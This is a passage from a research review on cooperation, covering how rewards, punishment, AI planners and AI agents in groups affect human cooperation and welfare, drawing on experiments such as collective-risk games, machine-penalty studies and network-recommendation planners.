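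Nguyen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, where each agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and then copies the neighbour with the highest score. In one scheme, the institution rewarded all cooperators whenever their number fell below a threshold. When the threshold was at least 90% but below 100% of the population, different reward sizes led to roughly the same level of cooperation, but the size that gave the highest welfare did not always cost the institution least. Minimising the budget for a target level of cooperation therefore does not reliably maximise welfare, even when agents meet only their neighbours.

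The reward that maximises welfare sometimes also maximises cooperation. Nguyen and colleagues found this in their calculations for a population where everyone meets, when rewards arrived in full and selection was strong enough.

### What happens when people punish one another

Players in these models copy whoever earns more, but people also punish out of anger, and may retaliate or change their behaviour before anyone fines them. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2002 that people will pay to punish free-riders even when they gain nothing from it. In their experiment, as described in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, participants in a public goods game saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce others' earnings. Groups changed every round, so a punisher could not expect to benefit from the target's better behaviour. People still punished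 defectors frequently, and contributions rose.

In 2008, Anna Dreber and colleagues had 104 college students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, in which they could cooperate, defect or pay to punish the other player. The option to punish increased cooperation but not the average payoff. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008), the five highest earners never punished, while those who earned least tended to punish most. The most successful players used something like tit-for-tat. Punishing may not have caused the low earnings, since players who met more defectors had both more reason to punish and less chance to earn.

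*When Punishment Pays* objects that this experiment by Dreber and colleagues is weak evidence about larger groups. In a pair, a player can already respond to a defector by withholding cooperation, so punishment adds an expense but deters little more. In a larger group, a fine can target only the free-rider, which withholding a contribution can't do. The paper also points out that the experiment made punishment an alternative to cooperating, while most experiments let people punish after they have chosen whether to cooperate.

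Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, studied pairs where one player could punish more strongly than the other. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

Whether punishment raises or lowers a group's earnings can depend on the length of the game. In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the long games, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not, because contributions stayed higher while punishment became rare. For example, if punishment costs a group 20 points in the early rounds and the extra contributions then bring in 1 point per round, the group is 10 points worse off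 after 10 rounds and 30 points better off after 50. Similarly, the fines in the table above cost a lot while many people defect and little once few do.

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 such features at once to find out how much they matter. They recruited 7,100 people online and placed them in groups of 2 to 20 for games of 1 to 30 rounds. The games came in pairs that were identical except that only one game in each pair allowed punishment. They measured efficiency on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything.

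In the first set of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had, but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. Without fines, the extra contributions would have raised efficiency by about 0.07. Punishment therefore used up roughly 0.15 of efficiency, about twice what the extra contributions added. People already contributed a lot without punishment, which left little room for improvement.

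Alsobay and colleagues then ran 20 new comparisons, each repeated with 8 to 12 groups. On average, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a smaller drop that could be due to chance. Results varied widely between settings. Efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.40 in one and rose from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

Whether members could talk to one another was the best predictor of how punishment would affect efficiency. The next best predictors were whether contributing was the default, whether people could contribute part of their money or only all or none, the number of rounds, whether they could see one another's earnings, and whether they could also give rewards. These features interacted. For example, how much a longer game helped depended on whether the group could communicate, so the finding about 50-round games may not apply to every group. Statistical models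 trained on the first set of games predicted the effects in the second set better than laypeople or experts did.

This is the strongest evidence available on peer punishment, because the researchers used the same procedures throughout and included conditions regardless of their results. It supports Han and colleagues' warning that punishment can raise cooperation while lowering welfare, but not a general rule against punishment, since some groups gained a lot.

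Concern for one's public image can encourage cooperation without taking money from anyone, and may work better than punishment. In *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment*, Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer (2016) ran cooperation games in a foraging society. Depending on the arrangement, participants could punish non-cooperators, build a good public image, or do both. All three arrangements increased cooperation, but average earnings rose significantly only when image alone was at stake.

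### When payments weaken voluntary cooperation

In the models, an incentive adds to any reasons people already have to cooperate. In some experiments, payments or fines displaced those reasons, an effect economists call crowding out.

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the staff to be on time, but the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy.

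Small payments can have a similar effect. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, school students collected money for charity. Those offered 1% of what they raised collected less than those offered nothing. Those offered 10% collected more than those offered 1%, but no more than those offered nothing.

Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach found in 2003 that the threat of a fine can damage reciprocity. In their experiment, one person sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the recipient decided how much to return. Some senders could announce in advance that they would fine a recipient who returned too little. Recipients returned less when senders made this threat, and they returned the most when senders could have made it but chose not to. Recipients apparently saw that choice as a sign of trust and returned more in response.

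Crowding out can reduce the welfare gained from rewards. Suppose ten people can each help someone else at a cost of 1 point, for a benefit of 3. Six of them help out of goodwill, so the group gains 12 points. An institution then offers 0.5 points for each act of help. If the payment destroys people's goodwill and leaves only self-interest, helping still leaves them half a point worse off, so everyone stops. If the institution offers 1.1 points, all ten help and the group gains 20. At an efficiency of 0.7, the institution spends 15.7 points to deliver 11, and the loss of 4.7 reduces welfare to 15.3. Raising the cooperation rate from 60% to 100% has therefore improved welfare by only 3.3 points. If the payments stop and goodwill doesn't return, the group gains nothing.

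The larger payment also changes what the cooperation rate measures. A helper who receives 1.1 points for giving up 1 now gains from helping even if no one reciprocates. A designer who wants members to keep cooperating without being paid should therefore measure what they do when no payment is offered.

Incentives don't always cause crowding out. The day-care fine was small, and people may react differently to a penalty they consider fair or had a say in choosing. But the experiments show that a designer can't safely follow the evolutionary models in estimating an incentive's effect from its size alone.

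### A planner that learns incentives and then stops

An AI planner can learn what incentives to offer and adjust them as behaviour changes. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) introduced such a planner, and Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes it in detail. Two learning agents play a game repeatedly, and after each round the planner can raise or lower either agent's reward by up to 3 points. It tries to maximise the agents' combined payoff from the game, not counting the points it adds or removes, and a small penalty discourages it from using more of them than necessary.

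The planner can't learn to set incentives by ordinary trial and error, because they affect only what the agents learn to do next, not the current round's payoffs. Instead, it calculates how an incentive would change each agent's next learning step, and how that step would change the combined payoff. This resembles the opponent-shaping method LOLA, except that the planner influences the agents' learning from outside the game.

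Baumann tested the planner on three games with R = 3 and P = 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 4, S = 0), both greed and fear give agents reasons to defect. In Chicken (T = 3.5, S = 2), an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator but does better by cooperating with a defector. In Stag Hunt (T = 2, S = 0), an agent has a reason to defect only if it expects its partner to defect.

The planner was active for 4,000 rounds. Baumann then switched it off and let the agents learn for another 4,000. The table gives averages over ten runs.

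| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation, no planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation, planner on | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation, after switching off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Combined payoff, no planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| Combined payoff, planner on | 5.98 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| Combined payoff, after switching off | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |

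Cooperation survived in Stag Hunt after the incentives ended because neither agent gains by defecting while the other cooperates. The planner only had to move the agents from one stable outcome to a better one, so it needed the incentives only temporarily. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation collapsed because each agent could gain by defecting as soon as the incentives disappeared. The agents had learned to respond to the planner's incentives, not to each other's behaviour, so they had no reciprocity to sustain cooperation without the incentives.

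In Chicken, mutual cooperation fell by almost half, with large differences between runs, but the combined payoff fell by less than 5%. This is because the two agents together earn 5.5 points when one cooperates and the other defects, almost as much as the 6 they earn when both cooperate. In some runs one agent started exploiting the other, which a designer who watched only the combined payoff would hardly notice.

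Keeping the planner on need not be expensive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it began by rewarding cooperation. Once the agents usually cooperated, it stopped rewarding them and punished defection instead, which by then was rare. The amounts it added or removed fell towards zero, although it still had to step in occasionally. Baumann notes that rewarding cooperators is cheaper than punishing defectors only while cooperation is the less common choice. This matches the simplified calculation for fines and rewards, and suggests that an institution should start with rewards and switch to the threat of fines once cooperation is common.

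Baumann also tried a planner that could only move points from one agent to the other. Mutual cooperation was still 98.9% in Chicken, where the task is to stop one agent from exploiting the other, but it fell to 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt it averaged 69.2% and varied widely between runs. Moving points between two defecting agents can't make mutual defection less attractive to both.

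The planner was much less reliable in Coins, the game in which two agents collect coins of their own and each other's colours. The agents' combined payoffs were somewhat higher than those of purely selfish agents, but they never learned to cooperate fully. In some runs, one agent earned far more than the other, and in one run an agent did worse than it would have if both had been selfish.

The good results in the simple games also depended on information that nobody has about people. The planner had access to each agent's internal settings and could calculate exactly how an incentive would change them. When it had to estimate the effects from samples of play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 98.7% to 61.3%, and the average incentive rose from 0.77 to 3.31 points per round. A planner dealing with people would also have to estimate how they learn. Its incentives could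 make them less cooperative, because people, unlike these agents, may begin with goodwill that incentives can displace.

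## How people respond when AI members of a group cooperate

An AI agent that helps without asking for anything in return can also make people less willing to cooperate. If the agent contributes enough to secure the group's result, people may stop contributing. They may also feel less obliged to return help from a machine than from another person, even when their help is still needed.

### The collective-risk game

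In the collective-risk game, a group must contribute enough to avoid a disaster. Researchers use it to represent problems such as cutting carbon emissions. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *The art of compensation*, studied a version in which each member starts with 1 point and can contribute 0.1. If at least three members contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, everyone loses everything with probability r, the risk.

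As with the shared path, a member's contribution changes the outcome only when exactly two other members contribute. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that exactly two others do so, multiplied by r, is greater than 0.1.

In the paper's mathematical model, 100 simulated people play the game in groups of six, each of which includes a fixed number of AI agents. The agents contribute with a fixed probability p. People copy others who earn more, as in Booker and colleagues' model, but they can't copy the AI agents. So unlike Samaritan AI, these agents can't spread cooperation by example.

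Terrucha and colleagues measured how often people contributed and how often groups reached the threshold. They compared the mixed groups with groups of six people, to see the effect of replacing some members with AI, and with smaller groups of people, to see the effect of adding AI agents.

The table illustrates the second comparison for AI agents that always contribute. Its results come from a simplified calculation, not from the paper. The calculation uses the paper's payoffs but leaves out random changes of strategy. Each cell shows the result before and after the agents join. Where more than one outcome is stable, the table gives the one in which the population would spend most of its time.

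| Group | Risk | People who contribute | Groups that succeed | Average payoff per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people, joined by two agents | 0.2 | 0% → 21% | 0% → 60% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| Four people, joined by two agents | 0.9 | 96% → 52% | 99% → 95% | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| Three people, joined by three agents | 0.2 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Three people, joined by three agents | 0.9 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 0.90 → 1.00 |

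When the risk is low, four people without agents don't find it worthwhile to supply three contributions. If two agents contribute, one person can supply the third, so some people start to cooperate. The agents therefore raise cooperation and success.

When risk is high, nearly everyone in a group of four people contributes. After two agents join, the group needs only one more contribution, and each person would prefer someone else to make it. Contributions settle at the point where about half of the people contribute. The chance that none of the other three contributes is then one in nine, so a person's expected gain from contributing is 0.9/9 = 0.1 points, equal to the amount they give up. In about 5% of groups, none of the four people contributes and the group fails. The agents contribute 0.2 points per group, but the four people together end up only about 0.02 points better off.

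Three reliable agents meet the threshold by themselves, so a person who contributes loses 0.1 points for no benefit, and nobody does. Group success can rise while human cooperation falls because everyone's contributions count toward success, but a person has reason to contribute only if the others will fall short.

### When more cooperative agents make a group fail more often

AI agents that contribute only some of the time can reduce a group's chance of success more than agents that never contribute. Terrucha and colleagues studied groups of three people and three agents at high risk, and found that success rates were high when the agents' probability of contributing, p, was low or very high, but lower in between. When p is low, people know they can't rely on the agents, so all three people contribute. As p rises, people's contributions determine the outcome less often, and eventually people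 stop contributing. The group then succeeds only when the agents contribute, so its success rate is roughly p.

A rough calculation for a risk of 0.9 suggests that people stop contributing once p reaches a value somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. The group's success rate then falls from over 90% to less than 70%, even though the agents contribute more.

The model exaggerates people's withdrawal because its formula assumes that all the agents in a group contribute together or not at all. In groups of two people and four agents, the agents then either meet the threshold alone or leave the two people one contribution short. People's contributions therefore never affect whether the group meets the threshold, and the model predicts no human cooperation. If each agent instead decided separately, with a 0.5 probability of contributing, exactly two would contribute 37.5% of the time. At a risk of 0.9,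 a person would gain about 0.34 on average from contributing, at a cost of 0.1, if the other person did not contribute. The all-or-nothing assumption may still suit agents that are copies of one system and respond to the same situation in the same way.

People can also cooperate more when reliable agents join. In an earlier version of the paper, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) also tried thresholds of one and five contributions at a risk of 0.9. When a group of six needed five contributions, adding cooperative agents led people to cooperate more because it made a difficult target easier to reach. With four reliable agents, for example, one of the two people has to contribute, and by the simplified calculation 89% of people would. A designer who wants people to keep cooperating in such a game should therefore use enough agents to make success realistic but too few to guarantee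 it.

The comparison group also affects how useful the agents look. Two people can't supply three contributions, so adding four agents to them can only help. But if the four agents replace four people in a group of six, the mixed group may do worse than the original six when the risk is high.

Some experimental evidence supports this kind of compensation. Terrucha and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three of the six members of each group were AI agents whose strategies had succeeded in previous games. These groups avoided disaster no more often than groups of six people, but the people in them earned more on average. This suggests that people contributed less and relied more on the agents' contributions.

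### Driving assistance and reciprocity

AI can also take over the work of coordinating with others. Hirokazu Shirado, Shunichi Kasahara and Nicholas Christakis tested this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023). They had 300 people drive robotic vehicles remotely in pairs. The two drivers met repeatedly and could take turns letting each other pass. Some vehicles braked automatically to avoid a collision, others steered automatically, and some pairs could send each other messages.

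Automatic braking made people more willing to give way. Automatic steering prevented reciprocity from developing, and drivers pursued their own interests instead. Messages helped pairs without automatic steering make mutual concessions, but people with automatic steering rarely used them.

Shirado and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether the technology supports people's decisions or replaces them. When a car stops automatically, its driver still has to settle with the other driver who goes first. Automatically steering out of the way removes that need, so the pair has less reason to work out a way of taking turns.

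After the researchers switched off the automatic steering, its effect persisted. In the collective-risk model, people start contributing again once they adapt to the agents' absence. The driving experiment suggests that a group may take longer to recover if its members never developed a habit of reciprocating. It can't show how long the effect would last outside the laboratory, or whether it would appear among drivers who already had that habit.

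### Generative AI in shared work

Using AI for one's share of a joint task can lower the cost of cooperating. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, modelled people who work in pairs and share the benefit equally. Each person can do the work at a cost cₕ, have AI do it at a lower cost cₐ, or do nothing.

A person who does the work adds b to the shared benefit and receives half of b, so without AI, a person gains by working only if b is above 2cₕ. If b is between cₕ and 2cₕ, the task is a social dilemma and nobody works. AI can solve this free-riding problem by lowering the cost of contributing from cₕ to cₐ. If b is above 2cₐ, people who would otherwise have done nothing gain by using AI.

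The welfare loss in the paper's title depends on a separate assumption, that AI work gets worse as more people use AI. This could happen through "model collapse", in which new models trained on text or images from earlier models produce less varied and less accurate results. In the paper's model, AI work adds b − mx to the benefit, where x is the share of people using AI and m is the strength of the decline.

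The table shows welfare per person for cₕ = 2 and cₐ = 1.5. The values of b and the two positive values of m come from illustrations by Baumann and colleagues.

| Benefit of human work (b) | No AI | AI without decline (m = 0) | AI with weak decline (m = 0.4) | AI with strong decline (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5: nobody works without AI | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.375 |
| 4.5: everyone works without AI | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.25 |

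AI reduces welfare only in the bottom-right cell. Half the people there switch to AI, and at that level of use AI work adds 1 point less than human work. Each user saves 0.5 points of effort but loses 0.5 points from the lower quality, so nobody gains by switching back. Welfare falls because the user's partner also loses 0.5 points without saving any effort.

Baumann and colleagues prove that, when people have enough incentive to work without AI, any stable mixture of human and AI work leaves them worse off than if AI didn't exist. The result holds for any form of decline, linear or not, that produces such a mixture. But by their formula, welfare with m = 2 would be highest, at about 2.53, if one person in eight used AI. The loss therefore comes from overuse, because users ignore the harm to their partners and to the quality of everyone else's AI.

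This is a second social dilemma, separate from the original temptation to do no work. In this model, AI can lower welfare only if its quality declines. The proof doesn't show whether or how much quality declines in practice, so it supports a warning about one possible feedback loop, not a general claim that generative AI makes groups poorer.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

In these models, people respond only to payoffs, so they would treat a machine and a person the same if both behaved identically. Real people, however, often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, a tendency Yasseri and colleagues call the machine penalty.

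In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), participants expected AI agents to be as cooperative as people but cooperated less with them. This is evidence against the explanation that people don't trust machines to cooperate. The study included nine experiments with five games, according to a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, a research funder. Participants cooperated less with AI agents only when it served their own interests, which suggests that they had no particular wish to harm the machine. They also felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI agents.

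The Trust game distinguishes a lack of trust from a weaker sense of obligation. The first player can end the game, giving both players 30 points, or leave the decision to the second player, who can then choose 70 points each, or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. Because the first player has already cooperated by then, a second player who takes the 100 points can't be acting out of fear of being exploited.

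The results may not apply everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared 600 new participants in Japan with 604 participants in the United States from the earlier study. Each participant played the Trust game or a Prisoner's Dilemma once, with either a person or an AI agent. Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI agent than with a person, whereas people in Japan cooperated equally with both. People in Japan also felt much the same about exploiting a machine as about exploiting a person.

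The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit machines too, perhaps less than Americans did, so they were not looking for this result. But they had only about 100 people for each role and type of partner, so the 95% margin of error for a difference between two cooperation rates can be about 14 percentage points. The Japanese results therefore rule out people cooperating much less with machines than with humans, but not slightly less.

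### Telling people that their partner is a machine

Machines can cooperate well with people who don't know that they are playing with a machine. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player games. They took the best one, which switches strategies according to how well each is working, and added the ability to send and respond to simple messages about its plans.

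In the last of three studies, 66 people played three games with one another or with this algorithm, on a screen that hid their partner's identity. Neither kind of pair cooperated often without messages, but when partners could exchange them, mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair and many participants could not tell the algorithm from a person.

In 2019, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested how people respond when they believe their partner is a bot. Participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and misled others. This separated the effect of a bot's behaviour from the effect of believing their partner was a bot. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants believed they were playing a bot. Their bias against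 bots persisted even as the bot kept cooperating.

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with 1,847 participants. Each played ten repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85. The partner was a person, an "imitator" algorithm that reproduced the choices of people in the first group, or an "optimiser" that had learned to maximise its earnings against the imitator. The researchers always told participants which kind of partner they had.

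The imitator behaved as much like a person as possible, so the gap between the first two conditions mostly reflects the partner's identity. At the two lower continuation probabilities, people began by cooperating in 47% of games with a person and 28% of games with the imitator. At the highest probability, they began by cooperating in 77% of games with a person and 65% with the imitator. These figures exclude each participant's first three games. The gap tended to widen as people played more games.

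People playing with the optimiser were also reacting to its behaviour. At the two lower probabilities it never opened with cooperation, and people did so in only 9% of games. At a probability of 0.85 it always opened with cooperation. The table shows what happened in those games, with average earnings per round.

| Partner | People who began by cooperating | Person's earnings | Partner's earnings | Combined earnings |
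|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 77% | 69.6 | 69.6 | 139.1 |
| Imitator | 65% | 66.3 | 63.4 | 129.7 |
| Optimiser | 57% | 87.4 | 56.1 | 143.5 |

People cooperated less with the optimiser than with other people, yet the human-machine pairs earned about 3% more in total than pairs of people. Blonski and colleagues did not test this small difference statistically, but it shows that a cooperative machine can keep a group's total earnings high even when people cooperate less. People earned 26% more than they did with a human partner, while the machine earned less.

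### When the label makes no difference

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found no machine penalty in an experiment with groups of three people and one bot. They described the bot as a person to some groups and as an AI to others. The final sample was 236 people, 122 of them in groups where the bot had the AI label.

The groups played a linear public goods game for ten rounds. Each member received 100 tokens per round, and the multiplier was 1.5. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. Participants saw only the group's total contribution.

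Average contributions in the groups with an AI label differed by only 0.4 tokens from those in the other groups, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens lower to 2.95 higher. The researchers had predicted that people would contribute less with the AI label. In both conditions, contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, and did so to about the same degree under either label.

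Participants then played one Prisoner's Dilemma with a member of their group. Roughly half cooperated, and again the rate did not differ significantly between groups with a member labelled as AI and groups that believed they were all human.

The bot's strategy also had no significant effect on contributions. People did not free-ride on a bot that gave everything, although they would in the collective-risk model. This may be because a linear public goods game has no threshold. A person who contributes a token gets back 0.375 whatever the bot does, so the bot's generosity never makes a person's contribution redundant. People also could not tell which member was generous.

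The evidence for equivalence is probably less precise than the confidence interval suggests, because the 236 participants played in about 80 groups, and members of a group influence one another. The statistical model adjusted for what each group gave in the previous round but otherwise treated participants as independent. The researchers also did not preregister their equivalence margin of 5 tokens either way. About one in five participants doubted that the group was as described, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

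### Rewards and punishments for machine partners

Kinga Makovi and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, found a machine penalty in a repeated public goods game with nearly 2,000 participants. Those who believed that all their partners were machines contributed less than those who believed they were playing with people.

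The researchers then let players reward one another, punish one another, or do both. Rewards alone and punishments alone each increased cooperation with supposed machines, but only the combination closed the gap.

The gap closed partly because the combination worked unusually well when people thought their partners were machines and added little when they thought their partners were human. The same arrangement may not raise cooperation by as much in a mixed group. Rewards and punishments also cost something, so closing the gap doesn't guarantee a higher total payoff. Mutzner and colleagues point out that their own groups cooperated equally under both labels without any rewards or punishments.

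### Who loses when people exploit a machine

The number of rounds doesn't explain these differences. Karpus and colleagues used single games and Mutzner and colleagues used ten rounds, but Blonski and colleagues and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues both found a penalty in repeated games. Group size doesn't explain the differences either, because Makovi and colleagues found a penalty in groups.

A better explanation is that people care about who else is harmed. In the Trust game, a second player who exploits a machine takes 100 points instead of 70. If the machine's 70 points would have been worth nothing to anyone, exploitation raises the real total from 70 to 100, so a player who wanted to maximise group reward would make the same choice as a purely selfish one. In the experiment by Blonski and colleagues, the researchers kept the machine's earnings. The instructions did not mention this, but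 participants in such experiments usually assume that no person receives the money.

In the groups of three people and one bot, nobody could exploit the bot without also harming two other people. A participant who withholds 10 tokens keeps the 10 but loses 3.75 from the pot, for a gain of 6.25. The other two people lose 3.75 each, so the three people together are 1.25 tokens worse off, even without counting the bot's loss. If the other three members are all machines, the participant gains the same 6.25 and no other person loses anything.

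Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and Nils Köbis tested part of this explanation in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2023), an online experiment with about 1,200 people. Participants were more generous to machines, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew that nobody would. When the researchers didn't explain what happened to the earnings, participants showed little concern for the machine's payoff. Designers may therefore be able to reduce exploitation by telling people, truthfully, whose time or money an AI agent is using. This matters for systems such as self-driving cars, because a driver who takes advantage of one delays its passengers.

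This explanation doesn't explain why people in Japan treated machines and people alike in games where Americans did not. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that their own result may also be because participants could not see individual contributions and so could not single out the AI. Their experiment can't separate this from the effect of having other people present, because every group included other people and hid individual contributions.

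Changing the number of machines would help to distinguish these two explanations. In the same game with two people and two machines, each token contributed would return only 0.75 tokens to the two people combined, so they would be better off as a pair if it were withheld. If concern for other people sustains contributions, the machine penalty should begin to appear in such groups even when everyone sees only the total. If the penalty is absent because individual contributions are hidden, it should appear when participants can see what each member gave, even in a group with only one machine.

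## AI planners that recommend who interacts with whom

An AI system can also influence cooperation without joining the game, by recommending which people should interact. This matters most when each person makes one choice for all their neighbours in a network, because someone who withholds help from a free-rider must withhold it from every neighbour, but can cut the link to the free-rider alone. The planner can therefore make conditional cooperation easier. It can also raise the group's total reward simply by giving free-riders more cooperators to benefit from.

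### The network game

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested such a planner on groups of 16 people playing for real money. In each of 15 rounds, a player either cooperated with all their neighbours or defected against all of them. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10, so every link was a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. The planner observed the network and everyone's latest choices, then recommended which links to make or break. Players could accept or reject each recommendation.

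The planner was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulated games for up to 50 million rounds. Its training reward combined the money players had accumulated with the quality of its recommendations. The main article doesn't give the weights of these two parts, so the planner's success can't be credited to group reward alone.

McKee and colleagues fitted the simulated players to the choices of people in groups without the trained planner. Each simulated player had its own disposition to cooperate. After the first round, its probability of cooperating also depended on how many neighbours it had and on the number and proportion of them that cooperated. Its probability of accepting a recommendation depended on whether the planner recommended making or breaking the link, and on whether the other player had just cooperated. A change in the network could therefore change how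 players behaved in later rounds.

### Why a short-sighted planner would add links

If players' behaviour were fixed, a planner would maximise the group's total by connecting every pair that included a cooperator. Each player who cooperates on a link adds 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 to the total per round, so a link between two cooperators adds 0.10, a link between a cooperator and a defector adds 0.05, and a link between two defectors adds nothing.

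Suppose eight of the 16 players always cooperate and the other eight always defect. The group gains 2 points per round if everyone has five neighbours, and 6 if everyone is connected to everyone else. But in the fully connected group, each defector gains 0.80 per round, while each cooperator, with seven cooperating neighbours and eight defecting ones, loses 0.05 and would be better off with no links at all.

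In an experiment with 208 people in 13 groups, McKee and colleagues tested a planner that tried to create as many links as possible. Cooperation fell steeply, and in their statistical model the downward trend was about twice as strong as in groups whose links never changed. They built this planner to test whether dense networks alone could explain the trained planner's success, not to study short-sighted maximisation. But it followed nearly the same policy as a planner that treats behaviour as fixed, so it is reasonable to infer that such a planner would also undermine cooperation.

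The group doesn't necessarily earn less when cooperation falls. A fully connected group in which 40% of players cooperate earns as much per round as one in which each player has eight neighbours and 75% cooperate. The main article reports the fall in cooperation under this planner but not the group's capital, so the experiment is stronger evidence of harm to cooperation than of harm to group reward.

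### What the trained planner achieved

McKee and colleagues compared the trained planner with three alternatives. On average, 69.5% of people cooperated in the first round. The trend in the table is the coefficient from the statistical model, and a negative value means cooperation declined during the game.

| Planner | People (groups) | Cooperation in the last round | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: links never change | 176 (11) | 42.8% | −0.24 |
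| Recommends changes at random | 208 (13) | 57.0% | −0.13 |
| Clusters cooperators together | 176 (11) | 61.2% | −0.07 |
| Trained planner | 208 (13) | 77.7% | +0.04 |

Only the trained planner increased cooperation over the course of the game. Its groups also had more capital than the others and little inequality. Training the planner at least partly on group reward produced more cooperation, probably because the simulated players cooperated less when surrounded by defectors. If the planner had exposed cooperators to too many defectors, its groups would have lost capital over a whole game.

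The planner's recommendations fit this explanation. The table compares how often the planner recommended each change, when it had the chance, with the link's value to the group in that round.

| Link between | Value to the group per round | Recommended making it | Recommended breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 0.10 | 99% | 3% |
| A cooperator and a defector | 0.05 | 58% | 50% |
| Two defectors | 0 | 0% | 100% |

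A short-sighted planner would never break a link between a cooperator and a defector. The trained planner recommended doing so half the time, which reduced the immediate total by 0.05 whenever the players agreed. In each of the first four rounds, it sent the average defector 1.4 recommendations to connect with cooperators, compared with 0.9 in each of the last four. It also increasingly recommended separating defectors from cooperators as the game went on.

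The result was a network with a densely connected core and a sparsely connected periphery. Cooperators made up 96.7% of the core, and defectors made up 61.2% of the periphery. A typical defector had only a few neighbours, nearly all cooperators, while a typical cooperator had many neighbours of both kinds.

### Why defectors started cooperating

Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators under the trained planner, even though they had fewer neighbours. This is possible because a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 0.40 per round, while a cooperator needs eight neighbours who all cooperate to earn the same.

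The planner therefore sustained cooperation without making it more rewarding than defection. McKee and colleagues suggest that cooperation spread because people cared about fairness and tended to conform. Either would be a form of reciprocity. However, the cooperators around a defector kept helping and got nothing back. In the models of unconditional help, self-interested partners learn to defect when they receive such help. The planner limited the harm by giving each defector few neighbours, and it relied on people responding to more than their own payoffs.

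To check that the planner's success didn't depend on anything more obscure, the researchers wrote a simple "encouragement" rule that imitated its recommendations using only the two players' latest choices and the round number. For example, the rule recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, it increased cooperation about as much as the trained planner did and produced the same kind of network.

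Another planner created about as many links as the trained one but ignored how people had behaved. Cooperation declined in its 12 groups, with a trend of −0.17. The trained planner's success therefore depended on which people it connected, not just on how many links it created.

### Clustering and conciliation

Earlier researchers had tried to protect cooperators by separating them from defectors. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used the same costs and benefits in 30-round games, also with 16 people. They added 16 simple bots instead of a planner that saw the whole network. Each bot was linked to one person, saw only its local surroundings and always cooperated. In each round, it offered that person a chance to make or break a link with somebody else. The table shows the share of people who cooperated,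 averaged over eight groups per condition.

| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A link change chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

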